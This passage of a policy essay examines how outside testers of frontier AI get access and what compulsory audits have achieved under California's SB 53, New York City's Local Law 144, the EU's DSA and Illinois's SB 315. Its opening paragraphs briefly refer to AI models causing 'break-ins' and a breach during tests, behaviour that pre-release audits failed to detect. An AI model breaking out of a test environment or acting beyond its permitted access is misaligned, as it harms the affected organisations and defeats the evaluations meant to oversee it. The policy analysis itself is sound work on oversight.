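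Those 30,000 runs would also have to resemble the situation that causes the failure. Anthropic's audits before release found no sign of behaviour this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. Repeating its existing tests any number of times would not have covered that situation, and a clean result for Opus 4.7 would not have shown that Mythos 5 was safe.

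### Access, accreditation or standard tests?

Guaranteed access should come first, because testers currently depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. In its four-company exercise, METR let each company withdraw without public notice and sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It won the right to publish without the companies' approval, but the GPT-5.6 Sol post a few months later needed OpenAI's approval.

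Longer access alone does not solve this. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined confidential data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff to find out how fast its models were improving. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. A law that guaranteed testers access would also need to let a regulator see the unredacted version, because otherwise the public would still have to trust the tester's conclusions.

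Anthropic's agreement with METR about the break-ins is a better starting point for such a law. It gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic says METR can take as long as it considers necessary. But Anthropic offered these terms voluntarily, and only after the break-ins.

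It would be more useful to standardise what testers report than the tests themselves, because models soon outgrow a fixed set of tasks and developers can train them to pass. Testers would report the model version, the safeguards in place, the time allowed, the number of attempts and how they scored cheating. Readers could then see whether two models were tested in the same way.

Accreditation is worth requiring for the most dangerous work, such as testing how well a model can hack with its safeguards reduced. A laboratory that only checks a chatbot's answers for bias does not need its network inspected. The requirement should also cover developers' own laboratories, since the Hugging Face breach began in a test that OpenAI itself was running.

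## What happens when audits and disclosure are compulsory?

By December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. Frontier developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but there was no good evidence that the law had made their commitments firmer or brought in more outside testers. New York City's law on hiring software has a longer record, which shows that compulsory audits may not happen when companies decide for themselves whether they need one.

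### Have frontier developers changed what they publish?

SB 53 seems to have led few companies, if any, to start publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, just before the law took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) also found twelve in September 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

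The prospect of legislation may have had some effect earlier. Companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but the deadline they had accepted in Seoul also fell that year.

Quality is harder to measure. Since SB 53 took effect, nobody appears to have repeated Stelling and colleagues' scoring of frameworks, or counted how many of the required model reports developers have published and how many of those name an outside evaluator.

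The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the *AI Safety Index*, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. For the later edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Grades run from 0 to 4.3.

The average for the five American developers fell slightly, from 1.87 to 1.78. Meta improved from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65. If SB 53 had greatly improved safety practices, the American scores should have risen. However, the average for the three Chinese companies fell further, from 1.04 to 0.74, so the reviewers may have become stricter. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. These figures could therefore hide a small benefit from the law.

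The summer edition describes the American frameworks as fuller than before but with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53. That gives her a stake in the result, which could lead her either to praise the law or to argue for a stronger one.

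### Do companies explain what they changed?

SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies to measure how much readers can learn about such changes from the companies' own accounts.

Suppose Marlow drops a promise to test whether its models help with nerve agents. If its changelog doesn't mention testing, the change is silent. If the changelog reads "we have updated our testing requirements", Marlow has partly announced the change, but a reader can't tell that it now promises less.

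Companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced:

$$\frac{118}{392} \approx 30\% \qquad\qquad \frac{118 + 134}{392} \approx 64\%$$

The companies left out 30% of the changes altogether and failed to explain 64% clearly. They did not clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

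The share of framework changes that companies did not clearly announce was 60% before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks with some explanation in both periods. Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined share hardly changed, from 61% to 63%.

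Another problem with using these figures to judge SB 53 is that more than a third of the later changes come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. In its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog and a justification within 30 days of any material update. That promise closely follows the wording of SB 53 and is probably the clearest sign of the law's influence on a developer's documents. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

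xAI is the most awkward case for SB 53. Zhu counts 44 material changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 frameworks, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and finds no published account of any of them. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", but an attorney general might reasonably ask the company for its justification.

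These numbers call for some caution because models made by Anthropic, one of the companies assessed, did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, their results often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. They differed much less on whether it had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% figure is more dependable than the 64%.

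### Training data, outside testers and the EU Code

Another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data since January 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Anthropic tried to address every item the law lists, while Google posted a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. The law got the companies to publish, but the information they published wasn't comparable.

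There is less evidence that the law has affected outside testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), published in November, reports that this testing still usually happens when a developer agrees to or pays for it. Most testers have worked online with a copy of the model, without access to the company's live internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026)).

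Access may now be improving for reasons other than legislation. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies with access similar to that of employees. No statute required this. The companies were under public and political pressure after the summer's break-ins, which may have done more for testers in a few weeks than SB 53 had done in eight months.

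Outsiders can say even less about the EU's Code of Practice because signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries (Inside Global Tech, *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice*, 2025). An Oxford project, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, matched documents from more than a dozen companies to the draft Code but expressly did not assess whether the companies complied.

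The public can't tell whether Mistral is keeping its promise to follow the Code. Mistral signed the whole Code, yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for its safety framework and urged it to publish a full one. Mistral may have given a framework to the AI Office in confidence, it may not need one because it has no model in the systemic-risk category, or it may be breaking its promise.

### New York City's missing audits

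New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain software to select job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *AEDT FAQ*.

The audit measures how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to fix anything.

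For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits in autumn 2023 as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

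The 5% may overstate how common published audits were. The researchers had found 14 employers with audits in a pilot study, and they put those employers on the list they sampled from. If all 14 stayed on the list, a random draw of 391 from 511 would have included about 11 of them. But the students probably missed some audits on badly organised websites. The employers on the list mostly hired graduates for professional jobs, so the figure may not apply to shops or warehouses.

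The numbers don't show that 95% of these employers broke the law, because an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose Marlow and Tarn both use the same program to score applicants in New York. Marlow needs an audit because it ranks people by score, while Tarn gives more weight to an interview and doesn't need one. Outsiders can't see which method either company uses.

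The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in the city. That is a change in conduct, but the study can't show whether it made hiring fairer.

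The published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 ratios fell below 0.8, yet in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers have a financial incentive to hide a bad result, because city fines for doing so could reach at most $547,500 a year, while publishing it could invite a much larger discrimination claim.

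The law also left auditors much to decide. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules specify the ratios but not whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision. The software's maker usually holds the data and code, which neither the employer nor its auditor can normally access. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor.

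### The Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city department had found one, and that he made 13 recommendations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

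The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, so enforcement that relies on complaints will miss the companies that hide the most.

The 17 cases were only potential violations, and they don't give a violation rate for the whole city. But the gap between 17 and one suggests that much of the failure came from how compliance was checked, as well as from the law's wording. The city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

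### The first audits of social media platforms

The EU avoided New York's first mistake by having the Commission designate each very large platform by name under the DSA, so a platform can't decide for itself that the audit rules don't apply to it. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Illinois's SB 315 doesn't limit how long a company can keep the same auditor.

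*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" about whether the platform complied with the Act. This accounting term means high but not absolute confidence. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable (*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023)). The platform must respond to these recommendations and explain why it rejects any of them.

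Large accounting firms did much of the first round of audits, which platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and KPMG audited TikTok. These firms know how to test a company's records and internal controls, but assessing how a recommendation algorithm affects users requires different skills.

Some of the DSA's duties are precise enough for an auditor to test directly. A platform must offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't use a profile of the user, so an auditor can open test accounts, select that option and check whether past activity on those accounts still affects the recommendations. The duty to assess "systemic risks" is much vaguer. An auditor can confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment but may have no agreed way to judge whether it was good enough.

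Researchers have therefore pressed for more direct testing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines four first-round reports, including those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and argues for auditing the algorithms themselves. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could sample a platform's content and analyse it against the law. An auditor could fairly reply that it must cover every duty in the Act within a year, and that "reasonable assurance" doesn't require it to repeat all the platform's work.

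The Grok case is a bad sign for these audits. The audits must cover X's duty to assess risks, yet X's annual risk reports left Grok out. Perhaps the auditors missed the omission, accepted X's view that Grok is a separate product, or objected without success.

### What makes a mandate work?

The audits of hiring software and platforms suggest five things to look for in a law: clear coverage, a defined standard, access for the auditor, publication, and an enforcer that checks without waiting for a complaint. The table applies them to the three main frontier regimes as well.

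| Law | Who decides coverage? | Standard | Auditor's access | What the public sees | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (in force) | In practice, the employer | A formula, with no pass mark | Often blocked by the software's maker | Full results, if the employer posts them | A city department that relied on complaints |
| DSA (in force) | The Commission | Precise for some duties, vague for systemic risk | Relevant data and premises | Redacted audit reports | The Commission |
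| SB 53 (in force) | Thresholds of compute and revenue | Mostly the developer's own framework | No audit required | Frameworks and summaries | The attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Same thresholds | Mostly the developer's own framework | "Materials reasonably necessary" | A redacted audit report | The auditor, then the attorney general |
| AI Act (in force), with the voluntary Code | Compute threshold or Commission designation | "State of the art", with more detail in the Code | Set out for evaluators in the Code | Summaries under the Code | The AI Office |

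The frontier laws do best on coverage. Marlow can't escape SB 53 by giving a model's answers less weight, as Tarn could with its hiring software. But a developer knows how much compute it used long before outsiders do. If it kept the figure secret and published nothing, outsiders might have to guess why there was no report, much as they do about Mistral's framework.

The standard auditors apply is a bigger weakness. Local Law 144 at least required every auditor to calculate the same ratio, while SB 315's auditors will mostly measure each developer against promises it wrote itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outside assessors should test frontier models, how much they should cover or how developers should disclose and act on the results. The federal FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would let an official set minimum requirements for frameworks.

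Publication can also work against the other conditions. New York employers had a reason to hide bad audits because the law required publication, imposed only a modest fine and gave no protection from lawsuits. A developer whose audit found a serious weakness might likewise prefer paying $1 million to publishing the result. Under the Code, a regulator gets the full report and the public gets a summary, which reduces that temptation but makes the public depend on the regulator. SB 315 gives both the state and the public a redacted copy, so neither is guaranteed the full text.

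None of this evidence measures how audits would affect a frontier developer. Only the studies of frameworks and training-data statements cover AI developers directly, and they examine documents rather than testing. The lessons from hiring and social media apply only by analogy. Compliance with the frontier laws should be easier to check than compliance with New York City's hiring law, because the city has thousands of employers, whereas only about a dozen companies publish safety frameworks. An official could read all the frameworks in a week or two.

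Better causal evidence comes from another industry. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, cited in *Null Compliance*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected industrial plants for a new kind of pollution audit. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

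Smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than a model's ability to help a terrorist, and the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But the experiment tested a problem that frontier auditing will also have, since Illinois will let each developer choose and pay its auditor. Assigning auditors at random would be hard with so few qualified firms, while rechecking a sample of their work would be much easier.

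Illinois's auditors will also need to see old versions of each framework. Suppose Marlow promises three tests per release and quietly cuts the number to one in March 2028. An auditor who reads only the current text in December will find that Marlow kept its promise. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. The AI Office can compare versions without such a law, because signatories of the Code already send it each new one.
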